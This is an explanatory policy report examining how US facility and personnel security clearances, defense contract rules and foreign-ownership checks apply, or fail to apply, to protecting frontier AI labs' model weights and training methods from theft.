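# Security clearances and defense contracts as ways to secure frontier AI labs

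## What frontier labs hold and why its theft matters

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Most of their value lies in information, mainly the files that contain their trained models and unpublished knowledge of how to build better ones. Foreign intelligence services, criminals and the labs' own employees can all have reasons to copy it. The United States has no general federal law that requires a lab to protect its most capable models from theft, but it has long had extensive security rules for companies that handle government secrets or sell to the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025). Companies accept these rules as a condition of the work. Several frontier labs now do such work, so the rules might also protect their models.

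### What a thief could take

A trained AI model is stored as a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, concentrates on weights because they are the product of everything expensive in a model's development. It cites estimates that training cost about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At 2024 prices, a thief could have run a stolen copy for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Besides the weights, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into, and computers to run the model. An engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it,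 and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway.

The size of the weights does help the defender. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so nobody memorizes them, and a lab has some chance of noticing when someone moves them.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training or running models, have no such protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), traces them through code, design documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Some take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement. Others fit in a few sentences, and these can be the most valuable. Experts at the study's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models are built on, could leak through an overheard phone call. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing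 power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

Stolen weights are useful immediately, but only as a single model that becomes outdated, whereas a thief can apply a stolen training method to every later model it trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. A rival who had obtained it before publication would have gained an advantage that compounded with each generation of models. But the rival would have had no working model from the theft, and would still have needed chips, data and good engineers to exploit the technique. A criminal group can therefore do a lot with weights but little with a training method except sell it. A state with its own AI industry wants both, and may well want the method more.

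Labs also hold unreleased models that are still in training, in testing, or used only by their own researchers. A thief could steal the weights of these models like any others, but the public has no equivalent models, and the lab may not have finished the safety work.

A thief who steals a model's weights can get around that safety work. A lab trains the model to refuse certain requests and surrounds it with filters, usage monitoring and the power to close a customer's account. The surrounding controls run on the lab's servers, so they don't apply when a thief runs the weights elsewhere. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, pointed out that whoever has the weights can strip out the safety training. The AI company Magic acknowledges in its safety policy, one of twelve compared in *Common Elements of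 Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the model evaluator METR, that its safeguards generally work only while its models remain "securely in our possession". The lab also can't recall a stolen copy or see what the thief does with it.

### Who might take it, and what would stop them

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 routes to a lab's weights, many of which involve no hacking. For each route, they estimated the chance that a single attempt would succeed against an ordinary technology company with basic defenses. For a capable criminal group, the estimate was 60 to 80 percent for bribing or recruiting an employee, but at most 20 percent for planting an agent among the job applicants. For a top-priority state operation, both estimates were above 80 percent. These are rough averages of opinion, and success means only that the step brings the attacker closer to the weights.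 A frontier lab should also be a harder target than the company the experts had in mind.

The labs take the risk of theft through job applicants and employees seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays *Financial Times* reporting that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community to monitor its own staff. In the filing for its share listing, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join.

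RAND compares defenses on a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system is at a given level if it can probably defeat the attackers in that level's row below. The last column gives a small selection of measures from the study's benchmarks, and each level also includes the measures for all lower levels.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
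| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who see an opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, an insider threat program |
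| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

An insider threat program is an organization's system for detecting employees who may steal, leak or sabotage its work. SL3 is the first level to include one. A lab at SL2 may have good security by ordinary corporate standards and still have no effective defense against a disgruntled researcher.

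The experts largely agreed about the bottom of the scale but disagreed about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a lab cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. Nevo and colleagues wrote that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024 and that getting there would probably take help from the national security community.

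In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and working toward SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some well below the rest. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want US labs to have the option of SL5. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) has the same wording, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3.

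That small discrepancy matters because level 3 is supposed to stop insiders. On either reading, a competent state could get in. The evidence is thin. It relies on anonymous sources, covers two companies, and uses a scale that was never meant as a compliance standard, so any rating is a reviewer's judgment. But it fits Thiergart's guess from a year and a half earlier and what the companies have promised. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, eleven dealt with the security of weights, but their commitments mostly did not extend to stopping a determined state. Anthropic's standard for its more dangerous models covered criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. xAI aimed to stop "a motivated non-state actor". Google DeepMind recommended SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but said that the whole field would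 have to adopt it together. A lab that adopts SL4 alone slows its own research while its competitors carry on.

### What guarding weights buys when open models are close behind

Some good models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured their lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. If a spy agency can wait three months and download a model as good as the one it would have stolen, expensive security for weights looks hard to justify.

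The objection is right about models that open ones have already matched. Nevo and colleagues make a similar point about published models, arguing that guarding a particular copy is pointless once the weights are public. Security can keep a model's capabilities from thieves only until open models catch up.

The lag between open and closed models is harder to measure than the 93-day figure suggests. Raschka counts from the day a closed model reached the public, and notes that labs may have had the same performance earlier in private. A thief inside the lab would have access to those unreleased models. The lag also varies by subject. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds about twice the gap in cybersecurity, one of the areas where people worry most about a model without safeguards. *How far behind are open models?*, a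 post on the forum LessWrong that draws on 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This difference would be expected if some developers tune their models to the public tests. All of these figures come from a period when labs have mostly kept their weights from being stolen. A successful thief would have no lag behind the stolen model and could keep the theft secret.

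Thiergart gives a different reply, that sabotage would be a threat even if Chinese developers caught up. Once AI models do most AI research, each advance could speed up the next, and a delay of weeks might decide who leads. A close rival would then have a strong reason to damage the other side's models or training data, preferably in a way that looks like ordinary underperformance. This argument is speculative because it depends on how fast automated research would go. It also supports protecting a lab's systems from tampering more than keeping its weights secret. Many of the same defenses would help with both, but Nevo and colleagues excluded tampering from their study, so a good score on their scale doesn't show that a lab is safe from sabotage.

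A third possibility is that the gap will widen, though estimates of the trend conflict. Epoch AI has published an average lag of three months, and its figure for the period since January 2026 is four months. The LessWrong post puts the gap at its narrowest in January 2025, around the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Raschka estimates that R1 was 130 days behind at its release, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which if anything suggests narrowing. The gap could still widen, for instance if labs use their best unreleased models for research and publish none of it, but the case for security shouldn't depend on that.

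The case for worrying about theft is stronger for the newest material, the unreleased models and unpublished methods that no one can download yet. A contract security rule that takes effect only when a lab delivers a finished model to a customer therefore doesn't cover much of the period when this material is valuable.

### Government information and company secrets

American security rules depend heavily on what kind of information a company holds. Classified information is information that the government has formally marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, such as a war plan. Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is unclassified government-related information that law or policy still requires its holders to protect, such as certain technical drawings for military equipment. Anything else that a company wants to keep private is its own secret. The law can punish someone who steals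 a company's secrets, but it mostly leaves the company to decide how well to protect them.

Model weights normally belong in that last category. A lab trains a commercial model for its own purposes rather than for the government, using its investors' money, and no official has marked the weights. The same is true of the lab's training methods, even if a foreign government wants them.

RAND uses government standards as benchmarks for its security levels. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, the federal standard for protecting CUI on contractors' computers, with a view to the top tier of CMMC, the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' cybersecurity. SL4 includes FedRAMP High, a demanding federal standard for cloud services. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret information in its most restricted compartments. The government therefore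 already has rules of roughly the right strictness for at least part of each level, but those rules don't necessarily cover a lab's models. A lab could, in principle, protect every classified document perfectly, keep its most capable model on a much weaker system, and still comply with the rules for classified information.

Rules for government information could apply to a company's model weights in several ways. The government might bring the weights themselves under one of its own categories. The lab might keep them on the same systems as information that the rules already cover. The rules might apply to people instead, since a researcher with a clearance remains subject to government checks while working on a commercial model. Or a contract might name the weights explicitly, the approach Congress took in Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense law for AI that the Pentagon acquires.

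## Facility clearances: what a company must do and which parts of it are covered

A company that wants to do classified work for the US government must join the National Industrial Security Program. The program's rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020). Their stated purpose is to protect classified information that the government discloses to contractors or that contractors develop. Five agencies share the supervision of these companies. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) supervises them for the Pentagon and 35 other federal agencies, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

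A facility clearance is a government finding that an organization, usually a company, is eligible for access to classified information up to a certain level. Despite its name, it applies to the organization rather than to a building. A cleared company may have no room where it can lawfully keep classified documents, and it may own buildings that have nothing to do with classified work.

### How a company gets a clearance and loses it

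A lab cannot apply for a facility clearance itself. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor the company, and the company's access to classified information has to serve a genuine government need. Sponsorship can come before any contract exists, for instance to let the company read a classified request for bids. But a lab could not get a clearance just because it wanted the government's help with its security. The Department of Homeland Security has a separate scheme for sharing classified information with companies that run critical infrastructure, but approval under that scheme does not count as a facility clearance.

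The sponsor shows the need for a facility clearance through DD Form 254, the contract's security specification. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's primer, explains that the form sets the security requirements and clearance level for one contract. A company with several classified contracts can therefore have several sets of requirements.

DCSA then checks the sponsor's reasons and the company's paperwork, looks for signs of risk, and starts the clearance process for key managers. If foreign ownership is a problem, DCSA negotiates a remedy before deciding. A DCSA briefing for small businesses describes this sequence (DCSA, 2024). The company must be organized under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful business conduct.

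The company also needs three officials with personnel clearances. The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility's operations, the facility security officer runs the security program, and a third official is responsible for the insider threat program. DCSA can require clearances for other directors and executives, or the company can formally exclude them from classified information. If the lab itself held the clearance, its chief executive would probably be the senior management official and would have to pass a government investigation, but its chief scientist might not have to.

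A company cleared to see classified material needs separate approval of its safeguards before it can keep that material on its own premises. Some contracts do not require this because staff only read documents at a government site. The safeguards are measures such as locked containers or, for anything too large or awkward for a container, a specially protected room called a closed area. Computers that process classified information need their own authorization. Sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that reveals sources or methods, has to stay in rooms that meet a stricter construction standard, ICD 705.

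The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out security reviews for as long as a company holds a clearance. It can end the clearance if the company no longer needs one, or revoke it if the company cannot or will not protect classified information. In both cases the company has to return the classified material or dispose of it as instructed. DCSA can also invalidate a clearance, which blocks new classified contracts but lets existing work continue if the customer agrees. Revocation and invalidation are serious threats to a company that depends on defense work, but less serious for a lab with mostly commercial customers.

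### What happens when a lab has foreign investors

A company can be under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) even if the foreign party never uses its power. The company must declare its foreign ties on Standard Form 328, including foreign holdings of 5 percent or more and foreign debts. DCSA then decides whether these ties need a remedy. Latham & Watkins' *DOD Proposes Rule Requiring Ownership and Control Disclosures* (2026) lists board resolutions and security control agreements as remedies for less significant influence, and special security agreements and proxy agreements for more significant influence.

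| Remedy | When it fits | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign investor cannot elect a director and has no right to a board seat | The board certifies that the investor will have no access to classified or export-controlled information |
| Security control agreement | The investor has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | A cleared American director with no ties to the investor joins the board |
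| Special security agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | The investor keeps a voice on the board, but independent cleared directors outnumber its representatives |
| Proxy agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | Cleared Americans exercise the investor's votes, and it keeps a say only in major events such as a sale or merger |

A voting trust works much like a proxy agreement, except that the owner also transfers legal title to its shares.

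Suppose that Americans control a US lab and a Gulf state's investment fund holds 6 percent of the voting shares, with no right to a board seat. The lab would have to declare the stake, but a board resolution would probably be enough to address it. If a Japanese technology company instead held 15 percent and could name a director, DCSA would more likely ask for a security control agreement. DCSA would consider the two strongest remedies only if that company took control. One of these, a special security agreement, would let the company keep some influence, but the lab would then face further government review before it could work with "proscribed" information, which includes Top Secret material, compartmented intelligence and special access programs (classified programs with extra restrictions).

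So foreign money is unlikely to keep a lab out of classified work as long as each foreign stake is modest and Americans remain in charge. But the remedies it would face do little to protect its models. A board resolution keeps the Gulf fund away from classified and export-controlled information, but it does not cancel a right in the fund's investment agreement to receive technical reports about commercial models, unless export rules cover their contents. A proxy agreement would come closer to protecting the weights, because it removes the foreign owner from management of the whole business, but a lab with mostly American owners would never need one.

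### Ownership checks on unclassified contracts

Congress has tried to extend these ownership checks to companies that handle no classified information. Section 847 of the fiscal 2020 defense law requires companies with Pentagon contracts above $5 million to disclose their owners and deal with any foreign influence that poses a risk. The Pentagon adopted an internal policy for this in May 2024. The rule that would put the duty into contracts was originally due in 2021 (King & Spalding, *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts*), but the Pentagon did not propose it until May 7, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Covington expected a final version later that year (*Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements*, 2026). None had appeared by early September, so the contract rule was not yet in force.

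Under the proposal, a bidder would file Standard Form 328 before the award, and the contracting officer could not sign until the Pentagon's system showed the company as eligible. If officials found a risk that could be reduced, the company would have 90 days from the award to put a remedy in place. For classified work, a remedy is mandatory once DCSA finds foreign influence, and it applies to the whole company. Under the proposal, the contracting officer would decide for each contract whether to require one. Latham & Watkins puts DCSA's expected caseload at about 41,000 a year, up from roughly 2,000, with 25 working days for each assessment.

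Commercial products and services would be exempt by default. A senior Pentagon official could still apply the rule to a commercial contract after finding a risk to national security "because of sensitive data, systems, or processes". The Pentagon had not yet chosen that official, so the proposal uses a placeholder. The Pentagon argues that a blanket exemption would undermine the law because the danger comes more from who owns a company than from what it sells. Yet when it estimated that the rule would affect 37,740 companies, it assumed that no purely commercial contract would lose the exemption. In its comments on the proposal, CODSIA (2026), a council of defense industry associations, asked the Pentagon to name the official and explain how the decision would work.

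A lab that sells the Pentagon the same model it sells to banks would therefore probably be exempt until the official decided otherwise. The test is loose enough to include a frontier model, though the Pentagon has given little guidance on how it would apply it. According to Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would lower the threshold to $500,000, though the full Senate had not voted on it as of July. That would bring in more small contracts, but the exemption for commercial ones would remain.

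Even if the rule applied to a lab, disclosing the lab's owners would not make its weights harder to steal. The lab would face security measures only if officials found foreign influence that posed a risk. Latham & Watkins suggests these measures might include a cybersecurity plan and annual audits, at least for entirely foreign-owned companies.

### Where the duties stop

Nearly everything else in Part 117 applies only where there is classified information. Only an official with written authority can originally classify information. A contractor can only carry existing markings forward to new material that restates classified information. The executive order behind the system limits classification to information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A lab therefore cannot classify its own weights to bring them under the rules, and an official would have trouble classifying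 a model that the lab trained with private money. The main exception is nuclear weapons data, which federal law restricts regardless of who produced it.

If a lab trains a model on a commercial cluster and then installs a copy on a classified military network, that network's rules protect only the copy. Anyone who works on the copy there needs a clearance. The original, which has the same weights, stays on the commercial cluster. It is not classified there and the lab decides how to guard it, so it is the more sensible target for a thief.

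If the lab trains the copy further on classified reports, the new weights could well be classified too, because they may contain the substance of the reports in another form. The lab would have to protect the new weights as it protects the reports, but its duties toward the original weights would not change. The training cluster would come under the rules only if classified material went into it, for example because an agency had commissioned a classified model. The lab would then need approval for the whole system and clearances for everyone who could access the material. Few labs would choose that for their main research cluster, which many engineers need to use every day.

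The rules also apply where people could see or overhear classified information by accident, even if their own work doesn't require it. A company that discusses classified information in an open-plan office would therefore bring many uncleared staff into the program. Putting the classified work behind a locked door avoids this and is sound practice for protecting the information. But it also means that a lab can comply most cheaply by keeping the covered part small, while the rest of the lab, including the researchers with access to unreleased models, can carry on as before.

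The same limit applies to the insider threat program that every cleared company must have. The eCFR text defines an insider as a member of the cleared staff, and it covers harm to a company's own information only when that harm affects the duty to protect classified information. An uncleared engineer who copies commercial weights does not obviously fit either part of the definition.

A lab can do more than the rules require. It could have its facility security officer advise on the training cluster, or build a server room for model weights to the standard of a closed area. But these measures would be voluntary, so DCSA could not revoke the lab's clearance just for dropping them.

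### Clearing a subsidiary instead of the lab

A lab can narrow the covered part further by putting its classified business in a subsidiary. DCSA considers the parent and the subsidiary separately. If it decides that the parent needs a clearance, that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. Otherwise the parent can stay uncleared, with a formal resolution excluding it from the subsidiary's classified information.

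Universities face a similar problem because most of their staff and students have no reason to see classified information. AUECO's *How to Become a Cleared Facility* (2022), a presentation for university export control officers, raises the option of having a separate company or foundation hold the clearance. That entity would be "sufficiently independent from the university (financially and legally)".

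If a lab set up a cleared subsidiary, the subsidiary would hold the government contracts, the secure rooms and the cleared staff, while the parent kept the weights, the training cluster and most of the researchers. Excluding the parent from access to classified information does not require it to guard the models it supplies to the subsidiary. The senior management official would be the head of the subsidiary, so the lab's chief executive might never undergo a background investigation. Foreign investors in the parent would still matter, because they would indirectly own part of the subsidiary.

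Such an arrangement keeps classified information away from people who don't need it, and it lets a lab with many foreign employees take on government work without reorganizing its research. A company can also limit its exposure without a subsidiary. Its headquarters must always be cleared, but its branch offices need approval only if they need access to classified information. An agency can also request a clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract if it gives a compelling reason and formally accepts the risk. In each case, knowing that the lab has a facility clearance would tell us almost nothing about the security of its weights.

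### What is known about the labs' own clearances

Companies may not use a facility clearance in advertising or promotion, so labs have little opportunity to announce one. But they may advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance, and these adverts are the best public evidence about clearances at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic states in one job advert that its US industrial security team "owns the company's Facility Security Clearances", along with its DD Form 254s. The job involves contracts with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, including work with compartmented information. This is close to a direct statement that the company is cleared. An earlier Anthropic advert, *Facility Security Officer*, linked the post to the National Industrial Security Program and to testing with government agencies for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Some of Anthropic's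 safety work therefore seems to have been one reason it joined the program.

OpenAI's job adverts are less explicit about the clearance but more detailed about the work. *Senior Special Programs Security Manager* describes a post in charge of security for compartmented information and special access programs. *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a post that involves getting staff the clearances and briefings that classified programs require. OpenAI was also looking for an industrial security lead in February 2026 (*Industrial Security Lead*, 2026). Such programs would be very hard to run without a facility clearance somewhere in the corporate group. If a foreign investor controlled OpenAI, a special security agreement would not by itself allow OpenAI to do this kind of work, because compartmented information and special access program information are both proscribed information.

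Job adverts are not enough to establish which legal entity holds a clearance, at what level, or with what FOCI remedy, if any. A lab that doesn't mention a clearance may still have one, because companies are banned from using their clearances for promotion. The only hint of how far the classified programs extend into research is in OpenAI's *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO*, which lists duties including NISPOM compliance, the construction of secure rooms, and security plans for public sector projects and "sensitive R&D initiatives". The last phrase could mean research for a government customer or work on OpenAI's own models. If it means the second, OpenAI has gone further than Part 117 requires.

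## Personnel clearances: how a person is investigated, approved and monitored

A facility clearance admits a lab to classified work, but each engineer also needs a personnel clearance to read anything classified. A personnel clearance is the government's finding that a person may have access to classified information up to a certain level. American industry has more than a million cleared employees, according to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*. DCSA makes 85 percent of all federal clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025).

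Suppose Maya, a research engineer who helps run training at a frontier lab, is about to join a project to adapt one of the lab's models for a Top Secret network. The lab has a Top Secret facility clearance. Maya is a US citizen. Her husband is an Indian citizen with a green card, and his parents live in Mumbai. She sold $400,000 of the lab's shares last year, and three years ago she took magic mushrooms at a festival.

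### What a clearance is not

Even with a clearance, Maya may read a classified document only if she has signed a nondisclosure agreement with the government and needs the document for her work. The agreement will still bind her after she leaves her job. The second condition is called need to know, and it means that a colleague with the same clearance on another project has no right to read Maya's files.

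A public trust determination is a separate government check for positions whose holders could damage public trust in the government but not national security. It gives no access to classified information.

Employer screening, such as reference calls and a commercial criminal record check, has no official standing. But a lab can screen anyone it hires, within the limits of employment law, whether or not the job involves government work. It is probably the only vetting that most people with access to a lab's commercial weights get.

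### The request and the questionnaire

Maya cannot apply for a clearance herself. The lab has to request it after deciding that she needs access to classified information for her work on a classified contract. Under the eCFR text, contractors must keep such requests to the minimum and not use them "to establish a cache of cleared employees". The lab therefore could not have Maya cleared just because she can copy its most valuable model. The weights are the company's own secret, and handling them does not require access to classified information.

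The government vets some people who never see classified information. It does so under SEAD 4, a 2017 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, who heads clearance policy as the Security Executive Agent. The directive covers anyone in a "sensitive position", meaning one whose holder could materially harm national security. But the position must be within a government agency or support one, so Maya's commercial work would not qualify. Extending such checks to lab staff who do no government work would need a new arrangement.

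The rule against spare clearances may loosen slightly. In March 2026 the Director's office reported that a policy on "overhead billet" clearances, for staff whose jobs no single contract pays for, was close to being signed, according to minutes from NISPPAC (2026), the advisory committee where government and industry discuss the industrial security program. The minutes give few details, but the policy may do little for researchers, because industry members seem to have meant the same policy when they discussed clearances for key management.

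After the lab makes its request, Maya fills in the SF-86, a long government questionnaire about her life. The lab's facility security officer checks that her answers are complete, but may not share them within the company or use them for anything else. If Maya reported a large debt to a foreign lender, the lab could not use that information to reconsider her access to model weights.

### The investigation and the wait

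The depth of the investigation depends on the level of access. A Tier 3 investigation covers Confidential and Secret information, but Maya needs Tier 5, which covers Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. Investigators use automated record checks where they can and interview people about anything that might count against her. Some agencies may also require a polygraph.

Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, is replacing the government's five investigative tiers with three, for low, moderate and high risk. In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, and the others are due to follow by the end of September 2027, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform. A simpler questionnaire will eventually replace the SF-86, but agencies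 collected only a few hundred of the new forms between April and June.

In September 2026 ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, reported these average times in days for contractor employees seeking a first clearance:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

The decision now takes longer than the investigation. DCSA told NISPPAC in March that it had completed many pending investigations, which sent a large number of files to the people who decide the cases. They had a backlog of 3,000 Tier 5 cases and 9,000 Tier 3 cases.

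Older figures tend to show shorter processing times, partly because they left out the slowest tenth of cases. By the older method, the council's report gives about 150 days for high-risk cases across the government, roughly double its target of 75. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) notes that the government-wide averages include very many military recruits, so the contractor figures are a better guide for a lab. Even those may not be exact, since GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, found significant reliability problems in the government's clearance data.

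Maya might not have to wait eight months. DCSA can grant temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, if it has found nothing that raises doubts about her suitability. Her drug use might disqualify her from temporary eligibility. An engineer who came to the lab from the CIA would probably be cleared much more easily, because agencies normally have to accept an existing clearance if the investigation behind it was thorough enough.

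The wait affects only Maya's classified work. In the meantime, she can keep working on the commercial training cluster and keep whatever access she has to the weights there.

### How officials judge the answers

An official called an adjudicator then applies the 13 guidelines in SEAD 4. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each guideline describes a concern, the facts that could disqualify someone and the facts that could offset them.

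The adjudicator judges the person as a whole, without a scoring system, and considers how serious any problem was, how long ago it happened, why it happened, and whether it might happen again. A single serious problem can be enough to refuse a clearance, and the adjudicator must resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

Maya's husband and his parents fall under the guideline on foreign influence. The adjudicator would ask whether someone could put pressure on her through them, and whether India is known to target Americans for classified information. Deep ties to the United States would count in her favor. Her share sale could look like unexplained wealth until she produced the paperwork. To address her mushroom use, she could point to the time that has passed and sign a statement that she will stay away from drugs and that any further use would be grounds for losing her clearance.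 Leaving the episode off the form could do her more harm than admitting it, because SEAD 4 treats deliberate omissions as a separate problem.

The personal conduct guideline does let an adjudicator consider whether someone has released an employer's proprietary information. If Maya had taken code from a previous lab, she could lose the clearance. But the adjudicator would have to know about the theft, and it would count only as evidence about her character.

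Refusals are rare. The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, the Pentagon body that hears contractors' cases, told NISPPAC that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. That figure includes people who had passed before and leaves out anyone whose employer never put them forward. Even so, a clearance is better evidence that investigators found no serious unresolved problem than that its holder is unusually trustworthy.

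### If the answer is no

Before the Pentagon can refuse or revoke a contractor employee's clearance, it has to give its case in a statement of reasons. Lawyers at the hearings office check these statements, and in the year to March 2026 they rejected 90 of 1,024 for factual or legal errors. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) would let Maya reply in writing and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. This gives her a real chance to correct mistakes, although the judge works for the Pentagon.

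Outside courts offer little more help to someone who is refused a clearance. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a naval facility that serviced Trident submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of past convictions and drinking problems, then dismissed him because the job required one. A federal employment board could review dismissals, but the Court held 5–3 that it could not review the merits of the clearance refusal. The Court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about how someone will behave, that the executive branch is responsible for that prediction, and that nobody has a right to a clearance.

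Lower courts have since applied the same reasoning when they review clearance decisions. They can still consider whether an agency followed its own procedures, and some constitutional claims can go ahead. But neither Maya nor the lab could expect a judge to decide that she was trustworthy.

This leaves a lab's cleared staff exposed to changes in government policy. At the March meeting, industry members complained that they had received no formal guidance on executive orders going back to January 2025. They mentioned the removal of clearances from former senior intelligence officials who sit on company boards.

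If Maya lost her clearance, the lab would have to cut off her access to classified information immediately, but the clearance rules would not require the lab to cut off her access to commercial weights.

### What a cleared person has to report

If Maya gets the clearance, she must follow SEAD 3, a companion directive from the Security Executive Agent (2017). She must normally submit an itinerary and get approval before a private trip abroad. If she changes her route, she must report the change within five business days of her return.

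She must also report any contact with a suspected foreign intelligence service, and continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or the exchange of personal information. She doesn't have to report casual public contact with foreign nationals. At an AI lab she could still have many relationships to report, because the directive treats anyone who is not a US citizen or national as foreign, including permanent residents. Agencies set separate rules for contacts that are part of her official duties, but a close friendship with a Canadian colleague would probably be reportable.

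With Top Secret access, Maya must also report foreign bank accounts and property, a new marriage, a foreign roommate who stays more than 30 days, and unusual gains of $10,000 or more. A large sale of company shares might well count as an unusual gain.

SEAD 3 also requires a cleared employee to report worrying behavior by other people, such as unexplained wealth or an unwillingness to follow security rules, but only if they too have classified access or hold a sensitive position. It does not require her to report an uncleared colleague who seems to be copying model weights. It also does not clearly require her to report a stranger's questions about unclassified training methods, unless she suspects that the stranger works for a foreign intelligence service. A lab's own policies could require staff to report both.

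### Continuous vetting

The government used to reinvestigate a cleared person about every five years. DCSA ended these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. Maya will instead update her questionnaire every five years, which DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) requires of contractor staff at every level. Between updates, automated systems will check criminal, financial and other records about her.

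When a check turns up something that might matter, the system raises an alert. Security staff review it and see whether Maya or someone else has already reported the problem. Investigators follow up if needed, and an adjudicator can reconsider her clearance. One of the newer sources is Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps a person's fingerprints and reports changes to their criminal record in real time. DCSA (2026) planned to start enrolling the wider contractor workforce on April 1, beginning with people whose fingerprints it had taken since May 2018.

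According to ClearanceJobs, DCSA has about 984,000 industry enrollments in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of the total at the current stage of the program, which implies a total of close to four million people. The council puts enrollment at 78 percent across the whole vetted federal workforce, including public trust positions.

Alerts are infrequent for any one employer. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board's blog, gives about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people in the last quarter of 2025, where "new" means that nobody had already reported the issue. At that rate, a lab with 200 cleared employees would get about nine a year, though well-paid engineers may have fewer of the debt problems that financial checks can pick up.

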